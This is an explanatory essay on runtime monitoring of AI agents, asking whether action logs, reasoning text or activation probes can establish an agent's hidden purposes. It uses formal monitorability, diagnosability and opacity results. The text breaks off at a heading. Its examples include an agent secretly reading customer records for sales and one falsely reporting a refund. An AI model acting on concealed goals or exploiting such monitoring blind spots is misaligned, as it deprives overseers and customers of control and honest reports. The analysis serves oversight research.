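# Whether action traces suffice to check requirements about AI agents' intentions

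## Requirements about intentions and what a monitor can observe

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as calling tools, sending messages and changing files. Companies that deploy agents give them rules, some of which concern why the agent acts. For example, an agent that handles support tickets for an online shop might be able to open any customer's record but have the rule "read a customer record only to resolve the current ticket". Runtime monitoring means checking such a rule while the agent is working. A second program, the monitor, reads events as they arrive and reports that the agent has kept the rule, that it has broken it, or that the events so far are not enough to tell.

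Rules like these are much older than language models. Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2011) collect several in *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies*. A Bank of America policy lets employees access customer information "for business purposes only". The privacy rule under HIPAA, the US law on medical information, lets hospitals use patient data for treatment, payment and a short list of other purposes. Yahoo told its users it did not use the content of their stored mail for marketing. The HIPAA rule is restrictive ("only for") and the Yahoo rule is prohibitive ("not for"), but enforcing either one requires finding out what an action was for.

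### Two runs with the same actions

Suppose a customer complains that the shop charged her twice for one order. The agent opens the ticket, reads her record, refunds the second charge and closes the ticket. This could happen in two ways.

| Step | Action in both runs | Goal in run A | Goal in run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the ticket | Resolve the ticket | Resolve the ticket |
| 2 | Reads the customer's record | Find the duplicate charge | Find the duplicate charge, and learn what she buys so as to sell her an upgrade later |
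| 3 | Refunds the charge | Resolve the ticket | Resolve the ticket |
| 4 | Closes the ticket | Resolve the ticket | Resolve the ticket |

Run B breaks the rule at step 2. The read did help with the ticket, but the rule includes the word "only", and the agent also had another purpose. The four actions are the same in both runs. If the agent later sends its sales pitch, the runs will visibly differ, but it may never get the chance, and the breach happened at step 2 either way. Tschantz and colleagues describe the same problem for a hospital auditor. A physician can do exactly the same things for different purposes, and the auditor sees only what the physician does.

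### Writing the rule down

A proposition is a statement that is either true or false at each step of a run. The ticket rule needs two of them. Let *read* be true when the agent reads a customer record, and let *other* be true when the agent reads for some goal other than resolving the current ticket, whether or not it also has the ticket in view. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, a set of lecture notes on the field, represents a run as a sequence of sets, one per step, each holding the propositions that are true at that step. The notes use the word "trace" for such a sequence. The two runs look like this:

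- Run A: {open} {read} {refund} {close}
- Run B: {open} {read, other} {refund} {close}

A trace in this sense can include facts that nobody outside the agent sees. The action trace is only the time-ordered record of what the agent does to the outside world, so it does not include *other*.

Linear temporal logic adds operators for time to the usual "and", "or" and "not". G stands for "always": G p is true if p holds now and at every later step. F stands for "eventually": F p is true if p holds now or at some later step. Either operator can do the work of the other, since "always p" means the same as "not eventually not p". Together they express a good deal. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, which applies this logic to language-model agents, give the example of a firm that must eventually pay every valid invoice it receives. That is G(invoice → F paid),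 and the firm complies whether it pays the same day or months afterwards. The ticket rule is simpler:

G(read → not other)

The formula requires that, at every step, if the agent reads a record, it does not read for some other goal. An if-then statement is true whenever its first half is false, so steps 1, 3 and 4 pass automatically and the result depends on step 2. The formula has a small gap, because a read with no goal would also pass. It assumes that the agent reads for some reason, which seems fair for a system that calls a tool in the middle of a task.

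### What a monitor can return

Both operators range over the whole future of a run, but a monitor can observe only the run so far. Runtime verification therefore allows three verdicts. In the version that Alamdari and colleagues adopt, the monitor returns "satisfied" if every possible continuation makes the formula true, "violated" if every possible continuation makes it false, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

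"Always" and "eventually" rules differ here in which verdict a monitor can reach. For F close, the rule that the agent must eventually close the ticket, the monitor can return "satisfied" as soon as the ticket closes, but it can never return "violated" while the run may still continue. For the ticket rule, which is an "always" rule, the monitor can return "violated" after one bad read, because no later conduct repairs it, but it cannot return "satisfied" while the agent might still read another record. These limits would apply even to a monitor that could observe everything, including hidden goals.

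If the shop shuts the agent down after each ticket, no read can follow the last step, so an all-seeing monitor could return "satisfied" at the end of run A. The shutdown is a system assumption, a constraint on which runs the agent can produce. Such assumptions matter a great deal for hidden intentions, because the fewer runs an agent can produce, the more each observation narrows down what it might intend.

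### What a monitor does not see

Real monitors see only part of each step. Bollig describes the loss with an observation function. Write AP for the set of all propositions and APₐ for those that observer *a* can see. If σ is the set of propositions true at some step, then

obsₐ(σ) = σ ∩ APₐ

At each step, the function keeps the visible propositions and deletes the rest. If the ticket monitor can observe only *open*, *read*, *refund* and *close*, the function turns run A and run B into the same sequence, {open} {read} {refund} {close}, so the monitor cannot distinguish them.

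The verdict must therefore depend on every run that the agent could have produced and that would have looked the same up to this point. It is "satisfied" only if the formula holds on all of those runs, and "violated" only if it fails on all of them. If the agent is capable of both run A and run B, those runs include one that keeps the rule and one that breaks it, so the verdict is inconclusive whichever took place. More observation might not settle it. A requirement is formally monitorable if, after any possible observation, some possible continuation would lead to a definite verdict.

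Bollig's function leaves one entry per step, even when the entry is empty, so if the agent spends a step making a plan and does nothing visible, the monitor can still count that step. The notes also allow a variant that erases empty entries, so the observer cannot tell how many steps have passed. In one of Bollig's examples, a healthy system shows the signal *p* at every step, and a faulty one shows nothing for a single step and then *p* again. An observer that counts steps detects the fault from the gap, but under the erasing variant the two runs look alike. An ordinary log of tool calls without timestamps behaves like the erasing variant.

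Errors can also arise before the formula is evaluated, when raw output is turned into propositions. Alamdari and colleagues call the component that does this the labelling function. It can be a few lines of code, a trained classifier or another language model. Labelling *read* is easy because the tool call is in the log. For a rule such as "greet the customer warmly", the labeller has to judge prose and can get it wrong. Their proof that the monitor's definite verdicts are correct assumes that the labeller makes no mistakes. A better labeller would help with warmth, but it could not determine *other* from the four actions alone, because they are identical in run A and run B.

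### Goals, beliefs, plans and intentions

The proposition *other* attributes a goal to software, and some readers will object to that. Creel's (2005) thesis on formal theories of intention, *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, quotes a permissive test from the AI pioneer John McCarthy. Under this test, ascribing beliefs or intentions to a machine is legitimate when the ascription carries the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps people understand the machine's structure or behaviour, or repair it. This test is enough for the ticket rule. "The agent read the record to prepare a sales pitch" has to state a fact about how the agent came to make the call, but the shop does not have to decide whether machines have minds.

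A belief is something the agent takes to be true, for instance that the shop charged this customer twice. A goal is a state of affairs the agent has chosen to bring about, such as a resolved ticket. A plan is a course of action for reaching a goal, such as reading the record, comparing the charges and refunding one of them. An intention is a goal or plan the agent has committed to. The philosopher Bratman (1987) treated intentions as elements of plans that can be partial, since someone can intend to resolve a ticket before working out how.

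Cohen and Levesque formalized this idea in logic in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990). In their central definition, an agent has a persistent goal that *p* if it wants *p* to become true, believes that *p* is not yet true, and will not drop the goal until it believes that *p* is true or never will be. To intend an action is, roughly, to have a persistent goal of doing that action while believing that one is about to do it. The belief condition excludes accidents, so an agent that deletes a file by mistake has not carried out an intention to delete it, even if it had one.

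Creel reports Munindar Singh's objection that, under this definition, an agent cannot intend the same action twice in a row, because having just done it, the agent believes that it is done. This would be odd for a support agent that looks up records all day, and Creel amends the theory to avoid it. More important for monitoring, the thesis also notes that Cohen and Levesque meant their theory as a specification for people who design agents, not as a logic for reasoning about the minds of other agents. A monitor of the ticket rule has to reason about another agent's mind. The theory defines intention but does not explain how an outsider could detect one.

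The sort of intention the rule is about also matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes intention for the future, the intention with which someone acts, and intentional action. The ticket rule concerns the intention with which the agent reads. An agent that intends to compile a sales list next week still keeps the rule if it reads this record only for the refund. Proving a breach would therefore require showing that the agent read this record for some other goal, not just that it has one.

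Tschantz and colleagues define that link in terms of planning. They consider an action to be for a purpose if the agent chose it while planning to achieve that purpose. Their main example is a physician who takes an X-ray at a hospital and sends the patient's record to his own private practice for a further test. The transfer is for treatment if it is part of a plan to reach a diagnosis. But the physician also stands to profit, so an auditor has reason to wonder whether treatment was the purpose.

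The paper checks whether an action was for a goal by removing it from the sequence of actions taken. If the remaining actions still achieve the goal, the action was redundant and was not for that goal. For example, if the X-ray already shows what is wrong, the transfer to the private practice adds nothing, and the claim that it was for the diagnosis fails. This test is weaker than requiring that the goal be impossible to achieve without the action, which would be too strict. A physician who must consult one of two equally good specialists needs neither in particular, but whichever he picks, the consultation is for the diagnosis. The goal also need not be achieved, since a medical test that found nothing can still have been for the diagnosis.

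This reading gives sensible results in several awkward cases at the support desk. A read that turned up nothing useful can still have been for the ticket. An agent that looks up a duplicate charge will also see the customer's home address, and it may have foreseen this. That alone is not a breach, because agents do not have to intend every side effect they expect. *Cohen and Levesque*, a 1994 survey page on the theory, lists this among the properties that any reasonable account of intention must have. If the agent opens the wrong Maria Lopez's record because it mistakes her for the customer who wrote in, the formula still holds, because the agent read the record for the sake of the ticket.

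### Three kinds of requirement

Some requirements concern only actions, such as the example from Alamdari and colleagues that an agent must not ship a product until payment is confirmed. If *paid* becomes true at confirmation and stays true, the rule is G(ship → paid), and a monitor can read both propositions directly from the shop's systems. The agent's reasons are irrelevant, so shipping early out of kindness still breaks the rule.

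Like the ticket rule, requirements about purpose allow or forbid the same visible action depending on the agent's hidden goal.

Requirements about belief include rules about honesty and deception. Suppose an agent tells a customer that her refund has gone through when the payment system rejected it. In one run, the refund tool wrongly reported success and the agent believed it. In another, the agent knew about the rejection. The customer gets the same false message both times, but the agent was dishonest only in the second run. A simple honesty rule for this case is G(tell → believe), where *tell* means that the agent says the refund has gone through and *believe* means that the agent believes it has. A ban on trying to deceive also involves a goal, because the agent must say something it believes is false so that the customer will believe it. Checking this ban requires establishing two hidden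 facts, what the agent believed and what it wanted the customer to believe.

The ticket rule and the refund rule are both intention requirements in the broad sense, because whether an agent meets them depends on its goals, beliefs or plans as well as its actions.

### Three channels and four views

An observation channel is any source of events that a monitor may read. The most widely available channel is the action trace, which contains tool calls, messages and file changes. A firm can record these even when it rents the model from a supplier and has no access to the model's inner workings.

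The reasoning text, or chain of thought, is what a language model writes before it acts or answers. In run B, it might contain a line about finding out what the customer likes to buy. Researchers use the term "faithfulness" for how accurately the text reports what produced the action.

Activations are the numbers that the network computes internally as it processes text. Nobody can identify a goal just by looking at them, so a monitor would use an activation probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from them. Running the probe requires access to the model's internals.

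A new channel adds propositions such as "the text mentions a sales goal" or "the probe's score is above 0.9" to the set APₐ of visible propositions, but it never adds *other* itself. Drawing conclusions about *other* from these propositions requires a system assumption that relates them to it, for instance that whenever the agent reads for another goal, it mentions that goal in its reasoning text.

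People who want to enforce rules like the ticket rule have four options. The first is to drop the hidden part and write requirements over actions only, such as "read only the record of the customer named in the open ticket". Run A and run B then both pass, and the agent that misread the name fails. The second is to keep the rule and infer the intention from the actions, assuming that an agent with a different goal would sooner or later act differently. The third is to let the monitor read the reasoning text as well. The fourth is to also let it read the activations, on the view that a goal that shapes behaviour must have some effect inside the network, even when the reasoning text doesn't mention it.

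The four views disagree about whether anything beyond the action trace should count as an observation of why an agent acted, and about how much one must assume about the agent before such an observation is enough to determine whether it kept the rule.

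## When a hidden intention can be decided from actions

How much a monitor has to assume about an agent depends on what would settle whether the agent met the requirement. Pnueli and Zaks proposed a test of monitorability in 2006 while working on PSL, a hardware specification language. A requirement passes if, after every finite sequence of events, some continuation would settle it. Ferrando and Cardoso (2021), in *Towards Partial Monitoring*, describe this as one of the most cited definitions of monitorability.

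"Ugly prefix" is the field's term for a sequence after which no continuation can settle the requirement. A monitor that keeps running after an ugly prefix wastes memory and computing time, which is why, under the definition, every sequence must have some continuation that settles the requirement.

### Monitorability for a given agent and observer

In its usual form the test assumes that the monitor sees every event and that the system might do anything at all. Neither assumption suits the ticket agent. The monitor cannot see its goals, and the shop may know something about how it behaves. Bollig therefore defines monitorability for a requirement φ together with a system model S, which fixes the runs the system can produce, and an observer *a*, who sees only some of the propositions. The pair (S, φ) is monitorable for *a* if:

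for every possible observation u, some possible observation uv extends u by finitely many steps, and φ either holds on every run of S that looks like uv so far or fails on every such run.

Hiding propositions makes more runs look alike, which can remove definite verdicts but never create one. Narrowing the model can create definite verdicts, because it leaves fewer runs for an observation to match.

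The ticket rule depends on the hidden proposition *other*. If the monitor could see *other*, the rule would be monitorable even without assumptions about the agent, because the agent could always make an improper read next, and the monitor would detect it. If the monitor cannot see *other* and assumes nothing about the agent, it cannot tell from any log whether the agent followed the rule, because the agent might have read every record for the ticket alone or might have had another purpose each time.

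A hidden fact can still be monitorable. In one of Bollig's examples, the monitor must determine whether an error it cannot see ever occurs. The system waits for a while and then either fails or succeeds. If it fails, a visible signal *r* appears together with the error and continues forever. If it succeeds, a different signal *s* appears and the error never occurs. At every point during the wait, *r* or *s* could come next, and either would allow the monitor to determine whether the error occurs.

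### Two runs that look the same

No sound monitor can give a definite verdict on φ while a run that satisfies φ and a run that violates it look the same to the monitor. Suppose the agent can produce two runs, w and w′, that give the monitor the same observations for the first k steps, and that φ holds on w but fails on w′. The monitor's verdict depends only on what it has observed, so at step k it returns the same verdict on both runs. "Satisfied" would be false on w′, and "violated" would be false on w. A sound monitor never returns a false definite verdict, so it must return "inconclusive" on both. The same is true at every earlier step, because the runs look the same up to that point too. If they look the same all the way through, the monitor never reaches a definite verdict on either.

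*Ain't No Stoppin' Us Monitoring Now* (Ciccone, Dagnino and Ferrando, 2022) equivalently defines a sound monitor as one that never contradicts an ideal monitor, which returns every definite verdict the observation supports.

The proof does not depend on how the monitor works, so a more capable model or a panel of human auditors reading the same log would face the same limit. They might correctly judge w′ far less likely than w, but a sound verdict has to rule out w′ entirely.

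A requirement is non-monitorable only if it has an ugly prefix, after which every continuation still matches at least one run that keeps the rule and at least one that breaks it. One pair of runs with identical logs is not enough to show this. After the refund, run A and run B, the one with the hidden sales purpose, have identical logs, but if the agent might still save a copy of the record for a sales campaign, some continuation would distinguish the runs.

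A requirement can also be monitorable even if the monitor never reaches a verdict. Bollig describes a system, S₁, that shows the signal *p* at every step while it is healthy. When a hidden error occurs, the observer sees *p* at that step and the next, and then *r* forever. The requirement "no error ever occurs" is monitorable here because *r* could still appear at any point. But if the system stays healthy, *r* never appears, and the monitor returns "inconclusive" for as long as it runs.

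### Three assumptions about the ticket agent

Now give the ticket agent one more action, *export*, in which it saves a copy of the customer's record outside the ticket system. To keep the cases simple, suppose that each run handles one ticket, includes exactly one read, and ends with a shutdown that the monitor can see. The shop might assume any of the following:

- **No mark.** For every run in which the agent reads for another goal, it could also produce a run with the same actions in which it reads only for the ticket, and the reverse.
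- **Always exports.** An agent that reads for another goal exports the record before shutdown. An agent that reads only for the ticket never does.
- **Sometimes exports.** An agent that reads for another goal may or may not export the record. An agent that reads only for the ticket never does.

| Assumption | Verdict after an export | Verdict at shutdown without an export | Definite verdicts available |
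|---|---|---|---|
| No mark | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | None |
| Always exports | Violated | Satisfied | Both |
| Sometimes exports | Violated | Inconclusive | "Violated" only |

Just after the read, the monitor returns "inconclusive" under all three assumptions. If the agent always exports, run B cannot happen in its original form, with four actions and no export. A log that reaches shutdown without an export therefore matches only compliant runs, so the monitor can return "satisfied". If the agent only sometimes exports, run B can happen and matches run A to the end, so the proof applies.

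Under the "always exports" assumption, an agent with another goal always produces an export, and nothing else leads to one. The first claim lets the shop conclude "satisfied" from a run without an export, and the second lets it conclude "violated" from a run with one. Suppose the agent also exports a record when a customer asks for a copy of her data. The second claim is then false, so an export no longer proves a violation, but a run without one still shows that the requirement is satisfied.

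Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages*, sort requirements by whether a monitor can reach only satisfaction, only violation, both or neither, so that programmers can avoid writing code for verdicts that can never occur. They also classify individual points in a run. Those categories assume full observation, but they also apply to what the ticket monitor sees just after the read. If the agent always exports, that observation is "neutral", since either verdict is still possible. If the agent sometimes exports, it is "negative", since the monitor could still reach "violated" but never "satisfied". If the goal leaves no mark, it is already an "ugly prefix", since neither verdict can follow. A shop that believes its agent sometimes exports should therefore plan for alarms but not for confirmation that the agent met the requirement.

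Under "sometimes exports" the rule is not monitorable in Bollig's sense, because a shutdown without an export is an ugly prefix, meaning that no later events can settle whether the rule was broken. The monitor can still catch some breaches. Ferrando and Cardoso describe a weaker property called existential monitorability, which requires only that some sequence of events has a continuation that settles the requirement.

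### Relying on an assumption

An assumption can let a monitor rule out an event that it cannot observe. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (Cimatti, Grosen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. After a start signal at time 0, event *a* must occur within ten time units and event *b* must not occur within twenty. The monitor cannot observe *b*. It records *a* at time 0, between times 6 and 7, and between times 15 and 16. Even at time 30, these observations alone do not show whether the requirements were met, because *b* might have occurred within the first twenty time units.

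We now also assume that *b* never happens in the first time unit, or within ten units after an *a*. The first *a* rules out *b* until time 10, the next until at least time 16, and the last until at least time 25. The monitor can return "satisfied" at time 16.

Cimatti and colleagues also give their monitor a fourth verdict, "out-of-model", for observations that fit no run the assumption allows. This verdict can expose some false assumptions. If the shop assumes that the agent exports only records it has read, an export without an earlier read would trigger it. But it does not catch the false assumption that the agent always exports when it has another goal. If the agent reads for a sales campaign and exports nothing, its log matches that of a compliant run, and the monitor wrongly returns "satisfied".

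So the action trace cannot confirm the assumption the table depends on. Cimatti and colleagues suggest taking assumptions from design models or from data collected while the system operates. Operating data would help with hidden goals only if someone knew the goal from another source, for example from tests in which the shop gave the agent a second goal and recorded its actions.

### How soon a breach shows

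Engineers who monitor machines for faults ask a closely related question, which they call diagnosability. Sampath and colleagues introduced the idea in 1995. Bollig writes a version of it with two new operators. Kₐ p means that observer *a* knows p, in the sense that p is true on every run that matches the observation so far. P p means that p is true now or was true at some earlier step. A system is diagnosable for a hidden error *e* if:

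G(e → F Kₐ P e)

Whenever an error occurs, the observer eventually knows that one has occurred. For the ticket agent, the error would be an improper read.

Bollig compares four systems, all of which show *p* at every step while healthy. In S₁, the observer knows about the error two steps after it occurs. In S₃, the system with the missing signal discussed under step counting, the observer knows at once. In S₂, the observer never finds out, because it sees *p* forever whether or not the error occurs. In S₄, *p* can continue for any finite number of steps after the error before *r* replaces it for good, so the observer eventually detects every error, but there is no upper limit on how long this takes.

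Whether the monitor can also confirm that the system is healthy depends on the deadline for detecting errors. Following a 2007 result by Wang, Yoo and Lafortune, Bollig proves that two guarantees are equivalent for a single observer: the observer learns of every error within D steps, and, while the run stays healthy, the observer knows that it was healthy up to D steps ago.

Detection implies clearance. Suppose a healthy run looked the same to the observer as a run in which an error occurred more than D steps ago. The observer would already know about the error in the second run, and so would also know of an error in the healthy run. But no error occurred there, and nobody can know something false, so no such pair of runs exists. A similar argument shows that clearance implies detection.

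Suppose the shop lets the agent run continuously, and that an improper read always leads to an export within ten steps while nothing else does. If no export has occurred by step 50, the monitor can clear every read up to step 40. If the agent could wait any length of time before exporting, as in S₄, the monitor would eventually catch every improper read but could never clear a read as proper. In the earlier version of the example, the shutdown served as the deadline.

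With a finite model of the system, a computer can check in polynomial time whether every error can be detected within a deadline of D steps. It searches for a run with an error and a run without one that look the same until D steps after the error. Bollig proves that such a pair exists exactly when the deadline fails, so the indistinguishable runs in the proof above are the only obstacle to timely detection. A language-model agent does not come with a finite model of its goals, so the shop would have to write one from its own assumptions.

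### Opacity

Security researchers study the same structure with the opposite aim, since they want the observer to fail. Yin (2026), in *Opacity in Discrete Event Systems*, describes opacity as the requirement that an outside observer can never be certain whether a system is, was or will be in a secret state. Bollig's formula for a secret event *s* is:

G not Kₐ P s

The observer never knows that the secret event has occurred. Bollig's simplest opaque system is S₂ with the error renamed as a secret, so a fault that engineers can never diagnose is equivalent, in security terms, to a secret that stays hidden.

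*Event Concealment and Concealability Enforcement in Discrete Event Systems Under Partial Observation* (2022) compares the definitions of diagnosability and opacity. Diagnosability requires that, after a bounded delay, every run that looks like a faulty run also contains the fault. Opacity requires that, for every run that reaches a secret state, at least one run that looks the same could have reached a non-secret state, so the observer can never be sure that a secret state was reached.

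If the ticket agent's other goal leaves no visible sign, its improper reads are opaque, and the shop is in the position of the intruder. *Opacity of Discrete Event Systems under Sensor Attacks* (2026) distinguishes strong opacity, weak opacity and non-opacity. The reads are strongly opaque when the goal leaves no visible sign, because every improper run looks the same as some compliant run. They are weakly opaque when the agent sometimes exports, because only the improper runs without an export look the same as a compliant run. They are non-opaque when the agent always exports, because every improper run can then be told apart from the compliant ones.

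Bollig's formula is one-sided because the observer can sometimes learn that the secret event has not occurred, but never that it has. The same holds for the ticket agent when an export can also have an innocent cause, since the monitor can sometimes clear the agent but can never prove a breach. Bollig also defines a two-sided form, under which the observer can learn neither, for secrets such as a person's health status, where the absence of a condition is also sensitive. Under the "no mark" assumption, once the agent reads the record, the monitor can neither clear the agent nor prove a breach.

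### Why waiting does not help

Some requirements cannot be monitored even when nothing is hidden. For example, the rule that an agent must keep returning to the ticket queue forever is written G F check. Bollig classes formulas of this form as non-monitorable under full observation, because any finite log could continue with endless checks or with none. However, if the run ends and the monitor has seen all of it, the monitor can decide any formula of the logic, because only one run matches the log and every formula is either true or false on that run.

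However, a monitor cannot decide the ticket rule when the other goal leaves no mark. After the shutdown, run A and run B both match the log, and no more events are coming. The shop could keep the log for ten years and replay it to better monitors without excluding either run. To tell the runs apart, the monitor would need an observation, at the read or later, that differed between them.

### What another channel adds

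The agent's reasoning text might supply such an observation. Suppose the monitor can also see a new event, *stated*, which is true at a read if the text before it states a purpose other than the ticket. The monitor keeps every definite verdict it could reach before, because any runs that look the same with *stated* visible also look the same without it. But it might not reach any new ones. If the agent can produce any combination of *stated* and *other*, some pairs of runs have the same actions and the same text but different goals, and the proof applies to them as before.

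The monitor needs a further assumption for each definite verdict.

For "violated", it needs such statements to be true, so that an agent whose text states another purpose did in fact read for that purpose:

G(stated → other)

For "satisfied", it needs the text never to leave the purpose out:

G(other → stated)

If only the first formula holds, a stated sales purpose proves a breach, but a text that mentions only the ticket proves nothing, because the agent may have had a purpose that it did not write down. If only G(other → stated) holds, a run that reaches shutdown without any such statement contains no breach. A statement proves nothing, because the agent might remark that the customer looks like a good prospect for an upgrade and then read the record only to find the duplicate charge. If both formulas hold, the monitor can treat *stated* as if it were *other*.

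These formulas correspond to the two claims in "always exports", and an event based on an activation probe's score would need the same pair. Formally, a sentence in the reasoning text is the same kind of evidence as an export, but the reasons for believing the assumptions are quite different. An agent that wants a sales list must eventually put the data somewhere to achieve its goal, while it may not have to write the goal down. Whether real reasoning text satisfies either formula is an empirical question. A channel that loses or garbles events would weaken both verdicts.

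It also matters whether one monitor reads all the channels. In another of Bollig's systems, a hidden error produces a signal one step later that reaches only one of two observers. Whichever observer receives the signal detects the error, so no error goes undetected. But neither observer can certify that a run has been healthy, because the signal might have gone to the other. The equivalence between timely detection and clearance, which holds for a single observer, therefore fails here.

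A shop could create this problem by accident. Suppose some sales goals show up only as exports and others only in the reasoning text, and the shop gives each channel to a separate monitor that can only raise an alarm. Together the monitors would catch every breach, but neither could confirm that the agent had complied, whereas a single monitor that read both channels could.

### Monitoring a rule that is not monitorable

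Developers of runtime monitors usually exclude non-monitorable requirements. For an agent that sometimes exports, this would discard a monitor that can prove some breaches. Ferrando and Cardoso propose partial monitors, which run while a definite verdict is still possible and stop once it is not. Their example is a rover that inspects a nuclear facility, where computing power may be too scarce to keep running a monitor that can no longer reach a verdict.

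Ciccone and colleagues supply the theory. They illustrate it with this formula:

(a and F b) or (c and G F d)

If a run starts with *a*, the requirement is satisfied once *b* occurs. If the run starts with *c*, no finite number of observed actions can show whether the requirement is met, because the remaining condition is that *d* occurs infinitely often. If the run starts with anything else, the requirement fails immediately.

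They prove that every requirement has two approximations that a monitor can check. The safety completion is the strictest requirement that follows from the original and whose violations can all be detected after finitely many steps. Monitoring it gives exactly the same "violated" verdicts as monitoring the original. The cosafety completion is the loosest requirement that guarantees the original and whose fulfilment can always be detected after finitely many steps. Monitoring it gives exactly the same "satisfied" verdicts. In the example, the safety completion is "a or c", and the cosafety completion is "a and F b". A combined monitor runs both and stops once neither verdict is possible. In tests on more than 100,000 random formulas and traces, their prototype took about a microsecond per event.

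Their theory allows any kind of observation, as long as each one is compatible with some behaviour, so it also covers a monitor that cannot see goals. If the ticket agent's other goal has no visible effect, the monitor should give up at the read. If the agent sometimes exports, the monitor should watch for an export and give up at shutdown. The shop would need to record this outcome as "gave up", because anyone who read "no violation" in the file would probably think the agent had kept the rule.

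For the agent that sometimes exports, the safety completion of the ticket rule is G not export. This is the rule the monitor actually enforces, and it refers only to actions.

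## The view that requirements should mention only actions

If the monitor observes only actions, the shop could limit its rules to actions. Researchers debated much the same choice in the 1990s, when they designed languages for communication between programs from different companies. That debate produced the strongest case for leaving out beliefs and intentions.

### A standard that required sincerity

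An agent communication language specifies a set of message types, such as "inform", "request" and "promise", and what each one means. KQML, which came out of a US defence research programme, was the first such language that many projects shared, but it split into incompatible dialects. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body, based its draft standard on Arcol, a France Télécom language that formally defined each message type.

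The definitions referred to the agents' minds. In Arcol, an agent could inform another agent of something only if it believed that thing itself, believed that the other agent did not, and intended the other agent to believe it. FIPA relaxed some of these conditions but still required the sender to believe what it said.

It was reasonable to assume sincerity in Arcol's original application, a program built to help a single user. The assumption fits a market less well, since agents that negotiate for different owners may have reasons to mislead each other. The other conditions caused trouble even between honest agents. For example, a seller could not repeat the agreed price to close a deal, because the buyer already believed it.

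### A standard needs a compliance test

Munindar Singh, a computer scientist at North Carolina State University, argued from 1998 onwards that a standard cannot depend on what agents believe. He formally defined the alternative in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*.

His argument starts from the purpose of a standard. When two companies' agents fail to complete a deal, someone has to find out which agent broke the standard, and the standard is useless if nobody can.

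He next argues that nobody can determine what an arbitrary program believes by inspecting it. In one of his examples, an agent called Avi tells another, Bob, that it is raining. To check this message against a sincerity condition, an inspector must determine whether Avi believes it. The inspector might look for the word "raining" in a data structure named "beliefs", but most programs have no such structure. Even if two programs had identical ones, they might behave so differently that it would be unclear whether they shared a belief. Without an agreed representation, anyone can claim anything about what Avi believes. Compliance would then depend on the documentation, so a designer could comply by adding a comment that the program is correct.

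Singh concludes that the meaning of a message should rest on the public commitments it creates. A bidder who raises a hand at an auction has made a bid, whether or not he meant to. A shopper who presses "submit" has authorized a charge to her card, whatever she believed at the time. Write C(x, y, p) for "x is committed to y that p". If x informs y that p, this creates the commitment

C(x, y, p)

If p is false, x has broken the commitment, and y can show this without knowing anything about x's beliefs.

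Singh's claim goes further than the proof about indistinguishable runs. The proof concerns a monitor that cannot see inside the agent, while Singh holds that existing theories of belief and intention do not give a unique answer even to someone who knows how the agent works. Michael Wooldridge replied that conformance can be checked if the program is available. A shop that rents its model from a supplier does not have the program, so the practical conclusion holds for the shop even if Wooldridge is right.

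The argument is strongest for agents that different parties build and run, because no party can make the others reveal their programs. The shop is in a better position, since it chooses its agent and can test it before use. Singh was happy for designers to use beliefs and intentions in building their own agents, and never objected to the concepts themselves.

### Labels and a temporal-logic monitor

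Alamdari and colleagues have built a modern version of this approach. Their system treats the agent as a black box, and a labeller supplies propositions to a temporal-logic monitor.

After each step, the monitor rewrites the formula into what the rest of the run must still satisfy. Under the invoice rule, it adds "eventually paid" to the formula when an invoice arrives and removes it when the payment goes out. If the formula becomes false, the monitor returns "violated".

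The main experiment compared this system with language models that judged the logs directly. The researchers had several agents deliver packages by truck, cook a meal and measure a temperature in simulated environments, under rules such as "do not drop things". The judges read each log with the rules in English. Some also got worked examples, and some got a correct list of the propositions true at each step. In the system, a language model only labelled the steps, and the monitor checked them against the rules. Each method's score, over 40 runs, combined how many of its findings were correct with how many of the true ones it found.

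The monitor with a language-model labeller scored highest in all three environments, and even small labellers did better than the largest models used as judges. Labelling accuracy was 98 to 99 per cent in the temperature task and 87 to 99 per cent in the kitchen, but only 77 to 79 per cent in the trucking task. Giving the judges the correct propositions did not reliably help, which suggests that they struggled more with order and timing than with recognizing events.

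A separate test on artificial logs supports the same conclusion. The models had to detect whether event B followed event A, with gaps of up to 1,000 steps. Smaller models began to fail at a gap of about ten steps, and their accuracy fell almost to chance. Frontier models handled this rule but showed a similar decline on a more complex one.

These scores measure agreement with the formula, because the researchers took the correct answers from their own monitor, run with perfect labels. They do not show that action rules capture what people want from an agent. The tested models, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are also well behind current ones, which may be better judges.

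One of the kitchen rules shows what can happen to a purpose when someone rewrites it. The agent may take the knife only if it will use it to chop, slice or dice something within the next four steps. With X for "at the next step" and *cut* for any of the three uses, this is

G(take → X(cut or X(cut or X(cut or X cut))))

The rule was presumably meant to stop the agent from taking the knife without needing it, but the formula only requires the agent to use the knife within a set number of steps. An agent that takes the knife to chop a carrot violates the formula if it spends five steps looking for the carrot. The formula also permits an agent to take the knife for no reason, as long as it happens to slice something three steps later.

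### Monitoring tool calls

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) tested a monitor that checks each tool call before it runs. The benchmark contained customer-service tasks in seven domains, including banking, healthcare and an online market. The company's procedures allowed some of the tasks but not others.

| Set-up | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
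|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 91% | 32% |
| Procedures in the agent's prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| Monitor over tool calls | 90% | 98% |

The second language model blocked so much that the agent could barely work. The monitor was as safe and barely reduced the number of tasks the agent completed. When the researchers switched to a weaker agent, the prompt's safety figure fell from 94 to 45 per cent, while the monitor's stayed at 98 because its verdicts do not depend on the agent's model. Two of the three authors work at Sponsio Labs, and their system grew out of the company's software, so an independent replication would be useful.

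The benchmark suits this kind of monitor because its procedures are already about actions, such as checking a policy before issuing a refund. In another test that used written customer-service policies, Xiao and colleagues kept only the 37 rules they could check from tool names, arguments and the order of calls alone.

### Rewriting the ticket rule

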